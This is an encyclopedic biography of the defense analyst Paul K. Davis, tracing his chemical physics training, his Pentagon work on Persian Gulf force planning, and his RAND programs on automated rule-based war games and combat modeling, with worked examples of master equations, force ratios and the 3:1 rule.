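# Paul K. Davis: From Chemical Physics at MIT to Defense Modeling at RAND

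## Physics training and government service, to 1981

Paul K. Davis (born 1943) is an American defense analyst who trained as a chemical physicist, served in the Pentagon under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and then spent most of his career at RAND, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. He is best known for directing a 1980s program in which computer models replaced human teams in war games, and for later methods of planning military forces without knowing which war they will have to fight. RAND's *Paul K. Davis — Publications* lists work from 1982 to 2023, on subjects from nuclear escalation to public support for terrorism. His career helps explain how governments use models because he first needed answers as an official and then built the tools as a researcher. A military historian of the same name, born in 1952, wrote *100 Decisive Battles*, and some catalogues mix up the two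 men's books.

RAND is a nonprofit institution that does research and analysis to inform public policy. Much of its early reputation came from systems analysis, which its staff began to develop in its first decade, 1948 to 1957. According to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the method grew out of the military operations analysis of the Second World War, which had dealt with narrower problems. A wartime analyst might work out the best depth at which to set off a depth charge, while a systems analyst would ask what mix of bombers, tankers and bases a country should buy for the next ten years, a question with many variables and several competing aims.

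Answering questions of that size requires a model, which is a simplified description of some part of the world, usually in equations or rules. Analysts use it to work out what follows from a set of assumptions. Defense planners depend on models because they must buy ships and aircraft years ahead and cannot test the purchase by fighting a war. A simple model of how long the United States would need to fly a division to the Persian Gulf would contain the number of aircraft, the load each can carry, the flying time, and the number of aircraft that each airfield along the route can refuel in a day. The planner can then change any of these and see how the answer changes.

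A war game is an exercise in which players take the sides in a conflict and react to each other's moves. The players make the decisions, whereas the airlift model has none. Specialists disagree on whether a game is a kind of model. The Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos* (2019) quotes Davis on a 2016 workshop of the Military Operations Research Society, where he noticed that some attendees thought human gaming was obviously a subset of modeling, while others thought it was obviously something very different. The disagreement bears directly on his own work, because replacing players with software assumes that rules can capture at least part of what players do.

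### Chemical physics at MIT

Davis took his bachelor's degree at the University of Michigan and his doctorate, in chemical physics, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to the biographical note in the National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005). At MIT he worked under Irwin Oppenheim, a specialist in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behavior of matter in bulk from the motions of its molecules. In 1972 they published two papers on vibrational relaxation in *The Journal of Chemical Physics*, one on gases and one on liquids.

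The atoms in a molecule vibrate as if joined by springs, and quantum mechanics allows the vibration only certain energy levels. A flash of light or a shock wave can leave far more molecules in the higher levels than there would be at equilibrium at the gas's temperature. Collisions then transfer the excess vibrational energy to the ordinary motion of neighboring molecules until the populations of the levels reach equilibrium, a process called vibrational relaxation.

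A master equation takes much less computation than following molecules collision by collision. It is a set of rate equations, one for each energy level. Each equation gives the rate of change in the probability of finding a molecule at that level, which is the flow in from other levels minus the flow out to them.

The simplest case has two levels. Suppose that collisions knock an excited molecule down at a rate of 1,000 per second and lift an unexcited one up at a rate of 100 per second. If *p* is the share of molecules in the upper level, then

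rate of change of *p* = 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*

The first term is the rate at which molecules enter the upper level, and the second is the rate at which they leave. The two cancel at equilibrium, when *p* equals 100/1,100, or about 9.1 percent. If a flash of light puts half the molecules in the upper level, the excess over 9.1 percent decays exponentially at a rate of 1,100 per second. The excited share falls from 50 to 22.7 percent after one millisecond and to 9.3 percent after five, when the gas has almost completely relaxed.

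The gas paper is subtitled *Some Constraints on the Use of Master Equations*, and even the two-level example depends on conditions that can fail. It treats the two rates as constants, although their ratio depends on temperature. If the energy released by the excited molecules raised the gas's absolute temperature by a tenth, the ratio of upward to downward rates would rise from 0.10 to about 0.12, and the equilibrium share from 9.1 to 11.0 percent. The equation also assumes that the chance of a jump depends only on the level a molecule occupies now, which is reasonable when collisions are brief and far apart. In a liquid, a molecule is always in contact with its neighbors, so there is no clear boundary between one collision and the next. Finally, the equation tracks only probabilities and omits the phase relations that quantum mechanics allows between levels.

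### From the Institute for Defense Analyses to the Pentagon

After MIT, Davis did research in physical science at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit organization near Washington that works for the Department of Defense. He then joined the department. According to the author's note to Davis (1982), *Observations on the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force*, he worked there for four years, from August 1977 to August 1981. His posts included Director of Special Regional Studies and Acting Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Regional Programs. The National Research Council describes him as a senior executive in Program Analysis and Evaluation, the office that examines the armed services' spending plans for the Secretary of Defense. By June 1982 he was directing the RAND Strategy Assessment Center, the home of the automated war games.

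Davis's 1982 paper, *Observations*, is his fullest account from that time of the defense of the Persian Gulf, the problem that occupied his part of the Pentagon. He wrote it for a convention of the International Studies Association in March 1982, seven months after he left office. The appendix is a conversation between a cynic and a "relative enthusiast". RAND issued the paper in a series that published speeches and other individual work without requiring rigorous peer review. Davis was also describing his own colleagues' work, so the paper is better evidence of how decisions moved through the Pentagon than of how good the results were.

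### The Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force

The Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force was a headquarters with a pool of units to draw on. The Pentagon set up the permanent headquarters on March 1, 1980, to plan for conflicts outside the NATO area. In a crisis, its commander would assemble whatever force was needed, from a battalion to several divisions with air and naval support. The pool included the 82nd Airborne Division, the 101st Air Assault Division, three carrier battle groups and between four and eleven wings of tactical fighters. Nearly all of these units already existed, which led critics to call the task force a publicity exercise. Davis answered that the weakness in 1979 had been in planning, joint training and readiness, meaning whether units had the spare parts, munitions and practice to fight at short notice. A new headquarters could address those problems without new divisions.

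Davis blamed the United States' neglect of the region partly on the reaction against the Vietnam War, which he thought had done its damage in combination with other causes. He pointed out that Defense Secretaries had discussed wars outside NATO in their annual reports in the 1960s but barely mentioned them in the reports from 1970 to 1979. Budget procedures designed for stable prices left readiness short of money when inflation was high. The services chose to buy aircraft, tanks and ships while they could and repair readiness later, reasoning that they couldn't do it the other way around. Officials also took money from readiness accounts one item at a time to cover shortages elsewhere, and nobody had a good way to see the total effect of the cuts.

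Policy had moved in the same direction. With American forces withdrawing from much of the world, Washington had to rely on friendly states in the Gulf, above all the Shah's Iran and Saudi Arabia, the "Twin Pillars". In Davis's account, this political necessity came to be seen as a virtue. If those states were reliable, planners could think of the "half war" that the Pentagon was supposed to prepare for, alongside a major war, as just an assortment of small conflicts.

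Davis criticized the analysts most sharply. He wrote that their studies in the 1970s were too hopeful about threats and American capabilities because they were anxious to avoid "worst casing", and that people in the Pentagon used "worst case" to mean "extremely unlikely". His example is a Congressional Budget Office study of April 1978 on the forces needed for distant wars. It repeatedly called a Soviet invasion of the Persian Gulf a "worst case", implying that Congress might reasonably decline to plan for it. Two years later, after the Shah had fallen and Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, the same invasion looked plausible and worrying.

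Davis did not excuse the analysts of 1978 on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen the events of 1979. He thought that excuse misunderstood the purpose of planning. He argued that the region's instability and Soviet interest in it had long been plain. More fundamentally, he thought a defense program should be robust enough that fairly large surprises do not leave the country exposed, so failing to predict a particular surprise is no excuse. The argument is strong, but it gives no rule for deciding which improbable dangers deserve money, and a planner who hedged against all of them would run out of budget. Davis addressed this difficulty at length in his planning work after 1991.

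Work on the problem began before the crisis, in 1977, at the separate requests of the National Security Adviser, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary's staff and the Joint Staff produced several detailed studies of what the United States could do in limited conflicts and how its ability to send forces abroad compared with the Soviet Union's. Davis, who joined the Defense Department that August, does not say which studies he worked on. He credits them with most of the program proposals of late 1979 and early 1980. Until then the proposals were, in his words, "items on a wish list". Pressure in Congress for higher defense spending, possibly as a condition of ratifying the SALT II arms treaty with Moscow, brought the first money in 1979. The hostage crisis in Tehran and the invasion of Afghanistan then persuaded President Carter and the country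 that the problem was serious, and Carter's public commitment to defend American interests in the Gulf shifted the debate inside the government from "whether" to act to "how".

Most of the paper describes the changes that followed inside the Pentagon. Robert Komer held the new post of Under Secretary of Defense for Policy from October 1979. Secretary Harold Brown gave him the lead on the Gulf, and Komer began getting offices that had worked separately to meet and share information. He also pressed for agreements that would let American forces use airfields in the region during a crisis. The Pentagon's budget sorted money by type, such as procurement or operations, so the task force's needs were scattered across categories. In the summer of 1980, several offices, including Program Analysis and Evaluation, gathered most of those needs into a single issue paper. This let senior officials debate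 the task force as a whole and protect its programs through the rest of the budget cycle. Davis estimated that the issue paper prompted about $20 billion in spending for fiscal years 1981 to 1987.

Airlift shows why Davis wanted planners to treat the whole effort as a "system problem". Analyses in 1979 and 1980 found that the speed of troop movements depended on the bases where transport aircraft would refuel, on the way and on arrival, as well as on the number of aircraft. If a hypothetical base could handle 30 aircraft a day, sending a thirty-first would not move troops any faster. The program therefore paid for fuel storage at foreign bases as well as for aircraft, and diplomats negotiated for access to more bases.

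Critics objected that this planning centered on the least likely threat, a Soviet invasion of Iran. Davis conceded that in June 1982 it seemed far-fetched to imagine Americans and Iranians fighting side by side. But he argued that the size and makeup of forces should be based on the most demanding plausible case. Smaller, more likely conflicts need their own plans but put less strain on the forces. He also argued that visible preparation would serve the aim of deterring an invasion, because governments imagine how a war would go before they start one.

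Davis's first argument holds only if a force that can meet the largest threat can also meet the smaller ones. His own list of shortcomings casts some doubt on that, because he complained that the services trained for armor and firepower in Europe and neglected the light infantry that mountains and deserts would require. His second argument is hard to test, since a decade without an invasion would fit his view and the critics' view equally well. His later work on capabilities-based planning gives far less weight to any single scenario.

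Davis was more critical of the rival proposal, a "maritime strategy" that would make the Navy and Marines responsible for the Gulf to avoid depending on local bases. He called its extreme forms "essentially a fraud". He argued that carriers could not sustain a major air war there without land bases and that the Marine Corps had only three active divisions for the entire world.

Davis was guarded about the task force's prospects. He expected the force that the United States could deploy quickly and sustain in combat to more than double by 1985. He also thought the Soviet threat was less overwhelming than it appeared on a map, because nearly all the Soviet divisions facing the region were reserve units that would need time to prepare. But much of the progress he described would not be in place until 1984 or 1985, and many scenarios could still end in debacle. Most of the units available to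 the task force also had assignments in Europe or the western Pacific, and some had assignments in both.

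## Automated war games at RAND, 1981 to 1990

Davis left the Pentagon in August 1981, and within a few months he was directing a RAND program meant to improve the kind of analysis he had criticized as an official. The program, the RAND Strategy Assessment Center (RSAC), built war games in which computer models made the decisions, so that analysts could run the same war many times under different assumptions. Its software became the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS).

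### The Pentagon's request

The program grew out of discontent among nuclear strategists with American studies, which usually estimated how much of a fixed list of targets each side's missiles would destroy. According to *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983), Fritz Ermarth and other analysts raised the problem in 1978 with the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Ermarth argued that Soviet planners paid more attention to surprise, timing and the survival of command posts, and that they saw a nuclear exchange as part of a larger war for Europe. If he was right, American calculations could be correct and still be of little use in judging what would deter Moscow.

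Andrew Marshall took the lead in finding a better method. He had joined RAND in 1949 and since October 1973 had run the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American military power with that of rivals (Schutte 2015, *Casting Net Assessment*). In November 1979 the Defense Nuclear Agency asked for proposals for a way to follow a conflict from the first crisis to the aftermath of a nuclear war, taking account of allies, supplies and communications. The agency did not think a more complex computer model would be enough, and it did not want a gaming center that only trained people or produced results nobody could repeat.

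In a traditional political-military war game, a Red Team plays the Soviet Union, a Blue Team plays the United States, and a Control Team handles everything else, including other countries, battle results and bad luck. These games bring out things that equations tend to omit, such as an ally's refusal to lend an airfield. Admiral Chester Nimitz said that games at the Naval War College had prepared him for every major event of the Pacific war except the kamikazes. But a game is slow and covers only one scenario, so nobody can say afterward what would have happened if the person playing the President had decided differently. An analyst can rerun a mathematical model as often as necessary, but modelers had usually left out leadership, morale and surprise because they could not calculate them.

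### The first Red Agent

Work began in April 1980 under Carl Builder, who concluded early that the way to control so many variables was to automate the players. William Jones and James Gillogly developed the first Red Agent, a model of Soviet decisions, which RAND demonstrated in January 1981. The model described any situation by its position on 15 scales, such as the location and level of the conflict. The developers had stored actions for a small number of situations, and the program chose the action for the stored situation closest to the current one.

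"Closest" meant ordinary geometric distance, so the program's choice depended on how the developers set the scales. In a made-up case with only two scales, the level of fighting and the level of alert, suppose the current situation is at (3, 2). Stored situation A, at (2, 1), calls for reinforcements, and stored situation B, at (6, 2), calls for an attack. A is 1.4 units away and B is 3, so the program sends reinforcements. If the developers decide that alert levels matter more and stretch that scale fourfold, A is 4.1 units away while B stays at 3, and the program attacks. Davis (1984), in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, acknowledged that the scaling was subjective and called this Red Agent essentially a black box. Still, the Red Agent persuaded officials that a program could make plausible decisions quickly.

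Davis wrote in April 1984 that he had been director for two and a half years, which means he started in the autumn of 1981. He had worked with theories and models but had never been a programmer, and he said he had not been "overwhelmed by the mystique" of artificial intelligence. He mainly wanted to put credible military content into the games.

### How a game ran

The system had four main agents. Red and Blue were the same program with different rules and data. The Scenario Agent, which James Dewar, William Schwabe and Thomas McNaugher developed, made decisions for all other countries, such as whether France would fight. The Force Agent tracked military units worldwide and calculated the results of combat. In a typical sequence, Red moved, the Scenario Agent worked out other countries' responses, the Force Agent carried out the orders, and Blue moved. A game ran for perhaps 10 to 30 superpower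 moves.

Red and Blue chose among analytic war plans, a concept Davis developed with Cindy Williams in 1982. Each is a branching set of rules that describes a military plan and when to change it. Davis and James Winnefeld illustrate the branches with an imaginary world of three countries. Red may invade country X by a fast plan or a slow one, and Blue may respond with conventional forces. The losing side may then start a nuclear war, in which case the other retaliates. For a real region, specialists studied maps, intelligence and human war games to find the paths a campaign could take and the points where a commander would have to choose. Winnefeld worked on this campaign analysis with Robert Levine.

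By 1984 a Red move began with a check on the current plan. Red kept the plan if events were still within the limits written into it. Otherwise, rules representing the national leadership provisionally picked a new plan, and the program usually tested it with a look-ahead, a game within the game that used Red's models of Blue, the other countries and combat. If the plan succeeded there, Red adopted it, and rules for the theater commanders filled in the details. If it failed, the program looked for another plan, first by changing the operational strategy, then the objectives, and finally the guidance on how far to escalate.

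Any of Red's models could be wrong. For example, Red might test an invasion against its model of Blue, which backed down, and then face a Blue that fought. Davis and Winnefeld designed the system to allow such errors because they thought a general nuclear war was more likely to come from miscalculation in a smaller conflict than from confidence that one side could win.

### Ivan 1 and Ivan 2

Nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a war, and specialists disagreed, so the RSAC wrote alternative versions of the Red Agent (Ivan 1 and Ivan 2) and the Blue Agent (Sam 1 and Sam 2). Ivan 1 was adventurous and contemptuous of the United States, while Ivan 2 was cautious and worried about American responses. Nine descriptors defined each Ivan, including willingness to take risks, opinion of American will, and readiness to accept heavy losses. Each descriptor had a few possible values, such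 as low, moderate or high. The descriptors gave the rule writers a consistent character to follow but did not determine the individual rules.

Davis and Winnefeld illustrated how the two would differ with a case in which Soviet leaders are considering an attack and the United States puts its forces on alert.

| American action | Ivan 1 | Ivan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide alert only | Regards it as a minimum measure and a sign of timidity; goes ahead | Becomes alarmed and adjusts the plan |
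| Forces also move to the region | Takes the threat more seriously | Becomes alarmed |

Suppose the plan is an invasion of Iran and the United States has only declared an alert. Ivan 1 runs the look-ahead with a timid model of Blue. The invasion succeeds, so Ivan 1 orders it. If the actual Blue Agent then sends troops, events exceed the plan's limits, and Ivan 1 has to choose again with a war already under way. Ivan 2 tests the same invasion against a more determined Blue. The invasion fails, so Ivan 2 looks for a less dangerous plan. The two runs have identical forces on both sides and differ only in the rules about Soviet leaders.

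Davis and Winnefeld suggested that pairing the cautious Ivan 2 with Sam 1 might produce two very different results. In some games the Soviet Union would be deterred from the start, but in others Sam 1 would push so hard and fast that Ivan 2 could not draw back from war.

### The 1982 experiments

Winnefeld documented experiments that the RSAC ran in 1982 with an interim version of the system. The conflict began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended in intercontinental nuclear war. The team treated the Asian campaign, the problem Davis had worked on in the Pentagon, in the most detail. A chart of five runs shows that the outcomes varied widely. In a run with a different American force posture, Red called off the operation because the Rapid Deployment Force arrived so quickly. Other paths led to a partition of Iran, and one led to nuclear war between the superpowers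 four moves later.

In their 1983 report, Davis and Winnefeld wrote that they had made too few runs, with data and models that were too rough, to settle questions of strategy. Their conclusions were about the method. They had feared that success might be all or nothing, but they concluded that automated war gaming was feasible and that even early versions could be useful. They recommended that the Pentagon commit to several years of development. They were assessing their own prototype, and although the experiments showed that it could simulate a war from beginning to end, they could not show that real governments would act in the same way.

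They also exposed a practical difficulty. The interim system needed four or five operators and a supervising analyst, and a game took about half a working day. Davis and Winnefeld estimated the size of a modest study with one starting crisis, two Ivans, two Sams, two patterns of allied behavior, four patterns for states in the region, three levels of force, 20 sets of battle outcomes and three settings for weather and other chance events:

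1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 20 × 3 = 5,760 games

Even at four games a day, the best rate Davis and Winnefeld hoped for from the next version of the system, the modest study's 5,760 games would take 1,440 working days. A study with more values for each variable, which participants would prefer, would need about 410 million games. Davis and Winnefeld expected to cut the number of games by a factor of three by rerunning only parts of games and recording some results without running a game. Random sampling might cut it by a further factor of three to ten. With both reductions, the modest study would need between 192 and 640 games, or 48 to 160 working days.

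### Artificial intelligence by hand-written rules

The AI of the early 1980s that most influenced the RSAC was the expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists, typically in the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". People wrote the agents' rules, whereas many later AI systems learn from large collections of data. Davis pointed out that the RSAC needed thousands of rules, while expert systems of the time might have 100, and that there were no true experts to consult, because nobody had fought a nuclear war or a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

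The first Scenario Agent used ROSIE, a RAND programming language that resembled English and was readable but slow. Norman Shapiro, Mark LaCasse and Edward Hall then developed ABEL, later known as RAND-ABEL, which converted English-like rules into the fast programming language C. Davis estimated that RAND-ABEL ran 500 to 1,000 times faster than the original ROSIE. It also accepted decision tables directly as code. A rule writer could enter a table like the one of Ivan's responses above, and a specialist on the Soviet Union could check it line by line.

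Because the rules were readable, a user who saw Red do something odd could trace the chain of rules behind the action, then either correct a rule or reconsider what seemed sensible. Davis also wanted the agents to warn the user when they had only very general guidance for a situation, since no set of rules could cover everything. He recognized that readable code could be clear in each line and still "opaque as a whole". The automated game was running in 1984, but he said it still had far too few war plans and rules for national leaders.

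The staff included political scientists, retired officers, physicists, economists and programmers, and Davis thought their different habits had delayed the program considerably. Physical scientists routinely drew diagrams with feedback loops, for instance, while software designers distrusted any arrow that pointed back up the page. Some misunderstandings went unnoticed for months. Davis's experience did not support the key role that the literature on expert systems gave to "knowledge engineers", specialists who interview experts and turn their answers into rules. At RAND, people with a deep interest in the military problem learned the AI techniques and did this work themselves.

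Later work divided the problem by level of command. In *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) addressed the decisions of presidents and Soviet leaders. Robert Howe worked with Davis on theater commanders. Bruce Bennett helped plan the new combat model and studied how to divide work between people and software. In *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, Bennett and Davis (1984) described a system in which any or all players could be automated, and reported that combining humans and machines effectively was itself a hard problem.

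### Soft factors, escalation and first strikes

Soft factors are influences such as morale, will and alliance cohesion that matter in war but are hard to measure. The RSAC could put them into decision rules as words, such as a "reluctant" ally or a "contemptuous" Ivan. In combat calculations, an analyst can turn a judgment about them into a multiplier. If ten divisions with poor morale fight at an estimated 70 percent of their normal strength, the model counts them as seven. The 70 percent is a guess, but leaving out the multiplier amounts to guessing that morale has no effect. Where the RSAC had no adequate model of an event, such as sabotage of a command post, it used "scripted models", which prescribed a result that specialists thought realistic.

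Soft factors were especially important in escalation. The RSAC's early work identified six reasons why leaders might lose control of a war: the desire to win or at least not to lose, stakes that grow as fighting goes on, forces that reward whoever strikes first, misperception, fatalism and poor communications. In *Concepts and Models of Escalation* (1984), Davis and Stan reviewed Soviet and Western writing on escalation and proposed a framework for comparing models of it.

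Davis applied the same approach to nuclear attack in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), part of a project on avoiding nuclear war funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. First-strike stability means that neither side is likely to launch a nuclear attack first. RAND's summary divides the problem into the chance that a crisis occurs and the chance that a crisis leads to a first strike. Davis concentrated on the second and held that it depends on how people make decisions in a crisis. Counting the missiles that would survive an attack is therefore not enough. The danger could rise even if both countries' forces stayed the same, because one leader had come to believe that the other was about to strike.

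### Conventional war in Central Europe

In the late 1980s Davis used the RSAS to study a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on the front through Germany. Analysts commonly judged the balance between the two sides by counting divisions. Davis and Howe (1990) objected in *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)* that such models focused on weapons and neglected strategy and command. Their analytic war plans for theater commanders included choices such as how many main sectors to attack, and where.

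A calculation shows why that choice matters. Suppose each side has 24 equal divisions on a front of eight sectors, and the defender puts three in each. The attacker can leave one division in each of six sectors and mass nine in each of the other two, where it then has a three-to-one advantage although the totals are equal. If the defender instead puts two divisions in each sector and keeps eight in reserve, it can send four to each threatened sector and reduce the ratio to nine to six. This works only if the commander recognizes the main attack and the reserves arrive in time.

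Davis reported the corresponding result from the RSAS in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents in the RAND Strategy Assessment System* (1989), the text of a talk he gave at the National Defense University in June 1988. When he varied the Soviet strategy in Central Europe, he found it was critical to the analysis. Most combat simulations buried that strategy in their data, where users were unlikely to question it.

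The finding mattered for arms control because negotiators were discussing deep cuts in both armies. RAND lists several papers Davis published in 1989 on stability at equal and low force levels, including one on the "operational minimum", the smallest force that can still hold a front. Equal numbers do not guarantee a stable balance. In the example above, if both sides cut their forces to 12 divisions, a defender with one division per sector and four in reserve might no longer be able to cover the ground.

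### Whose opinions were in the rules?

The obvious objection to the program is that the agents only reproduced their authors' opinions. Ivan was an American idea of a Soviet leader, and a computer could make that idea look more scientific than it was. Davis and Winnefeld wrote that they shared many of the skeptics' concerns and that the agents could be "no better than the programmed rules." They also said the games could not prove one strategy superior to another or predict the detailed course of a war.

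They replied that planners make assumptions about Soviet behavior whether or not they write them down. The scenario was an input in conventional studies but an output of the RSAC, so an analyst who wanted to reproduce the Pentagon's official planning scenario had to find out which assumptions about each country would lead to it. Colleagues called the system an "assumptions trap" for this reason. When experts disagreed, the analyst could run both sets of rules to see whether the disagreement changed the result.

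This is a good answer to the criticism that the opinions were hidden, but a weaker one to the criticism that they were wrong. Ivan 1 and Ivan 2 could show the range of Soviet behavior only if the real leaders fell between them. Davis and Winnefeld suspected that a few well-chosen Ivans would be enough for most purposes, but said they could not yet prove it. They also warned against treating a chart of many game results as a set of probabilities. If 60 of 100 runs end in war, that may reflect which runs the analyst chose.

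By 1988 Davis was more confident, telling the National Defense University audience that building Red Agents had "enormous, even revolutionary, potential". One of his two examples was NATO's policy of flexible response, under which the alliance would meet an attack with conventional forces first and might later use nuclear weapons. He found that writing rigorous rules for the policy could change basic ideas about how a war would escalate or wind down. On this view, much of the benefit came before anyone ran a game, when specialists had to state exactly what would make a leader escalate or stop.

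### What became of the system

The Pentagon had intended from the start to take over the finished system. In 1983 Davis and Winnefeld sketched a government center with 35 to 50 staff and expected it could begin work in early fiscal year 1986. They wanted the center to serve the Secretary of Defense's office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they hoped the armed services would adopt the software too. By release 3.0, in the late 1980s, naval analysts outside RAND were examining the RSAS as a way to model war at sea. That release offered two alternative models of each side's national leadership.

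The Red Agents represented the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991. During the 1990s, RAND developed the RSAS into the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, a simulation of military campaigns.

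## Planning under uncertainty, 1991 to 2008

After nearly a decade of work on the RSAS, Davis thought the Pentagon relied on combat models that few people had checked against real combat. In December 1989 he and a handful of model builders from RAND, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory spent several days discussing the problem. A draft white paper circulated in 1990, and Davis and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to Livermore, published the final version, *The Base of Sand Problem*, in 1991. It called the Defense Department's way of developing and using combat models "fatally flawed".

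### The base of sand

The Pentagon was about to depend on models more than ever. Simulations would replace many field exercises, and computer networks would let commanders in different places play the same war game. Davis and Blumenthal complained that officials were excited by faster computers and better displays but took little interest in whether the models' assumptions about combat were right.

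Officers learned false lessons from some models. Several large war games divided the map into hexagons and assigned each one average terrain, so players wrongly learned that whole regions were impassable. Many games gave so little weight to surprise and fast maneuver that attacks always failed without a big numerical advantage. Military organizations often accepted a new model because it produced the same answers as the old one in less time.

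When NATO asked in 1989 for the operational minimum on its front, estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the analysts who presented them did not at first mention the disagreement. In November 1990, when Washington was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models in use were based on the assumption that the United States would be defending.

Davis and Blumenthal blamed the lack of a real military science. The field had few journals and no proper textbooks, and it made little use of history. Analysts treated a model as a tool for one study. Davis and Blumenthal wanted "research models" to record what people knew about combat, including rival theories and uncertainties, and simpler "application models" to support particular decisions. They proposed an Office of Military Science with a budget of about $10 million in its first year and $30 million a year after that.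 It would pay for historical research, publications and comparisons between models. It would not certify models, because Davis and Blumenthal feared that agencies would use "blessed" models to shut out competitors.

The paper drew on its authors' experience rather than a systematic survey of models. It also recommended more research money for institutions like their own. But they had firsthand knowledge of the work, and they admitted that a method for adjusting force strengths in the RSAS had not yet been calibrated or tested.

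By February 1991 the Pentagon had an interim office for modeling and simulation. Officials there had access to the 1990 draft, but Congress had also been pressing for action, so it is unclear how much the paper contributed to the office's creation.

The complaint dated back to at least the 1970s. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), by the historian Shawn Woodford, quotes RAND studies from 1972 and 1975 that urged the Pentagon to shift money from building models to basic research on combat. Woodford adds that Pentagon war games before the 1991 Gulf War reportedly predicted tens of thousands of American casualties, far more than occurred. He argues that the same weaknesses persisted in 2017.

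Model builders disagreed. One who had worked on an Army training simulation said Woodford had misdescribed how it calculated losses, and Woodford corrected the post. Another commenter said the Army had been checking its campaign models against the 2003 invasion of Iraq since 2007. That is a real test, but one short campaign against a weak army provides little evidence about a war between equals. In December 2018 *Phalanx*, the magazine of the Military Operations Research Society, published an article by three Army analysts that the Dupuy Institute described as partly a rebuttal.

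*Combat Modeling Issues*, a 1997 appendix by Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver to a National Research Council study, reported a consensus that the Pentagon's theater-level models were severely flawed. The three thought critics exaggerated, however, since some models handled maneuver better than their reputation suggested. The Pentagon had kept the combat calculations of the RSAS but largely lost its automated players, and they noted that many of its advanced features, notably the decision models, no longer existed in working models.

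Davis was still making the case nearly twenty years later. In remarks on the 2016 workshop, which the Dupuy Institute quotes, he complained that the Pentagon's standard "data" mixed facts with highly uncertain assumptions and that its analysis of uncertainty was seriously inadequate. He wrote that he had "demurred on these matters for many years" and cited the white paper as an example.

### The 3:1 rule and models at several levels

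Multiresolution modeling means building one model, or a linked family of models, that people can use at several consistent levels of detail. A planner might enter an aircraft's kills per day directly, or enter its sorties, weapons and accuracy and have the model calculate the kills, and the two results should agree. Davis knew the idea from his training in statistical mechanics, which relates the motions of molecules to a gas's temperature and pressure. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had also sponsored the white paper, funded a trilogy of RAND papers on the subject, and Davis wrote the introductory one in 1993.

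His clearest example concerns an old rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Suppose 12 divisions attack 8 along a front of four sectors, and the defender puts 2 in each. The attacker can send 6 divisions into one sector and 2 into each of the others. The ratio is then 3:1 where the main attack falls but only 1.5:1 overall, so the rule is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it applies to a sector or the whole theater.

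Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, worked out the answer with the Lanchester square law, a pair of equations from the First World War. If *A* and *D* are the strengths of the attacker and defender in a sector, then

attacker's losses per day = *k* × *D*

defender's losses per day = *m* × *A*

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Davis defined the break-even point as the force ratio at which both sides lose the same fraction of their strength per day. That happens when (*A*/*D*)² equals *k*/*m*. For a break-even ratio of 3:1, *k* must be nine times *m*, so a defending division dug in on good ground must destroy nine times as much per day as an attacking one.

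In the four-sector example, the attacker in the main sector loses 9 × 2 = 18 units of strength for every 6 the defender loses. Since the attacker has 6 divisions there and the defender has 2, both lose the same share of their strength in that sector, so it is at break-even. But the attacker has 12 divisions in the whole theater and the defender has 8. If the other sectors stay quiet, the attacker loses twice as large a share of its total force as the defender does, so the theater is not at break-even.

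Under these assumptions, the two sides break even across the theater when the overall force ratio multiplied by the main-sector ratio equals nine. An attacker with a 1.5:1 advantage overall therefore needs 6:1 in the main sector. In Davis's nominal case, both sides hold a third of their forces in reserve. The attacker concentrates on a fifth of the front and accepts being outnumbered three to two everywhere else. The break-even ratios are then about 1.6:1 for the theater and roughly 5.5:1 in the main sector. Under other plausible assumptions, Davis found break-even theater ratios from 1.2:1 to 2.1:1.

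The break-even ratio rises if the battle lasts long enough for the defender to bring in reserves and troops from quiet sectors, because the attacker's concentration then loses its value. A corps commander can often move battalions within a sector fast enough to do this, so the 3:1 rule may hold for both battalions and divisions. Moving forces between sectors takes longer because of distance, supply and disagreements among allies. In mobile warfare, where the defender has no prepared positions, Davis put the theater break-even ratio at 0.8 or 0.9, so an attacker could win even with the smaller army.

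A detailed model of fighting in one sector omits the factors that turn a sector result into a theater result, namely concentration, reserves, and the speed of decisions. Adding up the results of detailed battle models can therefore give the wrong answer for the war, however good each model is. Davis concluded that modelers should work from the top down as well as from the bottom up, and that a good commercial board game could sometimes be a better check on a theater model than a detailed simulation.

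Davis's figures are less reliable than his reasoning. He chose the square law because it made the algebra manageable, and he said it described most combat poorly. The Dupuy Institute, discussing the work of the political scientist Stephen Biddle, notes that nobody has found empirical support for either the 3:1 rule or Lanchester's theory. Planners should not treat 1.6:1 as a requirement, but the problem of moving between levels would arise with any law of combat.

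### Exploratory analysis and the halt problem

During the 1990s the Pentagon wanted to know whether aircraft and long-range missiles could stop an invading armored column before it reached its objective. Analysts called this the halt problem. In a simplified case, the column advances 50 kilometers a day and stops once it has lost 2,000 vehicles. The defender has 100 aircraft that each destroy two vehicles a day, or 200 in total, so the column stops after 10 days and 500 kilometers.

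| Aircraft | Kills per aircraft per day | Days to halt | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 500 km |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 km |
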